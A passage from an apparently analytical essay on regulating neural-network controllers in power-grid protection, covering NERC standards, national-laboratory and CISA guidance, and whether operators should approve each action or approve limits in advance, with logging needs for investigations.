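The exclusions are sensible for conventional equipment. A distributed relay has only a few settings, and planners already simulate whole UFLS programmes under another standard. They could simulate learned relays too, but would need a copy of each relay's neural network. AGC has less protection, because BAL-005-1 covers only its data, not how the program turns the area control error into orders. Poor performance would show up quickly in normal operation, but a wrong response to a rare event might go unnoticed for years.

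Some learned load shedding would still need a review, because the exclusion covers schemes made up only of distributed relays. A learned controller in a control centre that decided which feeders to disconnect would not be excluded. As an example of a possible limited-impact RAS, the standard gives a centrally controlled scheme that sheds load when voltage is low.

The definition also says that a RAS detects "predetermined system conditions", and an owner could argue that a neural network responding to any combination of fifty measurements does not do this. A fixed arming threshold would weaken that argument. NERC could remove the doubt by explicitly including learned controllers in the definition, whatever equipment they replace.

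There is no sign that this will happen soon. NERC expects most of its standards work over the next three years to focus on computational loads, cloud technology, AI tools and a new process for writing standards. The August 2026 draft of its plan for this work does not explain what the part on AI tools will cover. An update to the load-shedding standard has to wait for the new process, which NERC expects to have fully in place in the second half of 2027.

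### Official guidance

Most official guidance on AI in grid control consists of questions and principles, with few thresholds that a system must meet. Stewart and colleagues, at the Idaho National Laboratory, put autonomous grid control in their highest category of consequence. They suggest that uses in this category may need a fallback and conditions for manual control, while others, such as customer energy reports, can tolerate more automation. They also warn that there is no standard way to test AI for every situation on the grid. If AI causes an event, they add, it may be unclear whether the manufacturer, the AI vendor, the utility or the operator is liable.

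The laboratory also rated how serious the consequences of not using AI would be. It rated them as high for fault detection but only "moderate" for autonomous control, where it reasoned that people alone may not be able to manage an increasingly complex grid. These ratings are qualitative judgements, but they suggest a stronger case for caution in autonomous control than in fault detection.

A newer text from the laboratory, *Cognito Framework Workbook* (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to the limits on conventional schemes. Utilities using it write down what an AI system will not do, which is a first step towards an action set. They also have to consider what returns the system to a known safe state when its outputs leave their expected range or its confidence falls too low. For the safe state, the workbook suggests conservative, rule-based operation or a conventional control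 system that stays active as a backup. Other questions cover how staff test retrained models and who may approve changes. But the workbook is explicitly not a compliance checklist, so a utility could answer every question and still have no limit that a coordinator could enforce.

Other guidance is broader. In *CISA's AI Guidance to Power Plants*, Wills summarises principles from the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, for AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. The first two are to understand AI and to consider how to use it. The European Union's AI Act will set requirements for AI used as a safety component in electricity supply, but the EU has postponed them until December 2027.

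### Approving actions or approving limits

NERC's November 2024 white paper on AI says that operators should have the final say. ERCOT similarly describes machine learning in real-time operations as a source of recommendations that help operators decide faster. Jones and colleagues want AI to assist human judgement rather than replace operational expertise. The alternative is to treat a learned controller like a conventional RAS, whose limits people approve in advance without approving each action.

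The argument for approving each action is strongest when operators know something the controller doesn't, such as that a generator has just come back from repair and its staff don't yet trust it. Limits set in advance can't cover circumstances that nobody thought of. Approval also keeps operators in practice. Stewart and colleagues warn that staff may lose the skills and awareness to run the grid without AI, or to recognise when it makes a risky decision.

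Nobody can approve an action within 83 milliseconds, but operators could approve a plan before the contingency. The controller might propose tripping units 3 and 5 if line 2 fails, and a simple device would carry out the approved plan if the line failed. This preserves some human judgement, but the plan becomes outdated as the flow changes. The owner would also have to decide what the device should do if an operator doesn't respond to a proposed plan. Keeping the last approved plan could be dangerous after a large change in flow, so a cautious fixed table would be a better default.

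Approving plans also takes a lot of attention. Checking one suggestion every five minutes takes almost five hours a day, so checking a plan for each of the three lines would take over 14. If the operator checked only the plans that had changed, and one in ten had, this would take about an hour and a half a day, which is feasible for one controller but not for ten.

Even an attentive operator can't tell by looking whether units 3 and 5 are enough to keep the grid stable. The operator would need a simulation, and a program could run the same simulation and reject bad plans without waiting for approval. Human approval is therefore most useful when operators know something that isn't in the data. A screen that lets them mark a unit as unavailable would let them supply much of that information with far fewer decisions. Dispatchers already make this kind of choice for some conventional schemes.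 An owner who still wants operators to approve every plan could test them by including deliberately wrong plans in training exercises and counting how many they catch.

Both approaches need good records, because a RAS owner normally has 120 days to analyse an operation. An owner who retrains monthly may replace the network several times in that period, and so has to keep every version that was in service. The owner also has to log the arming status, the network's choice, any change by the blocking device, the final command, and the measurements as the controller received them, which may differ from the true values. Recording fifty measurements 60 times a second, at four bytes each, takes about one gigabyte a day, so storage is not an obstacle.

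If the limits were approved in advance, an investigator can check from this log whether each command was permitted and whether the limits worked. If an operator approved the plan, the investigator can see what was on the screen and that the operator clicked "accept" after four seconds, but not why. The operator, if interviewed, may not remember one approval among dozens. Responsibility could also shift to an operator who had a minute to judge a decision that planners would have studied for months.

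For sub-second schemes, approving limits is the only realistic choice, and conventional schemes already work this way. For slower tasks, such as setting voltage targets, an operator can also approve individual actions if there are few enough to examine. That approval shouldn't replace a review of the limits. Under NERC's definition, a sequence that only an operator can start is not a RAS, so adding an "accept" button could exempt a learned controller from the coordinator's review even though it could still trip the same generators.
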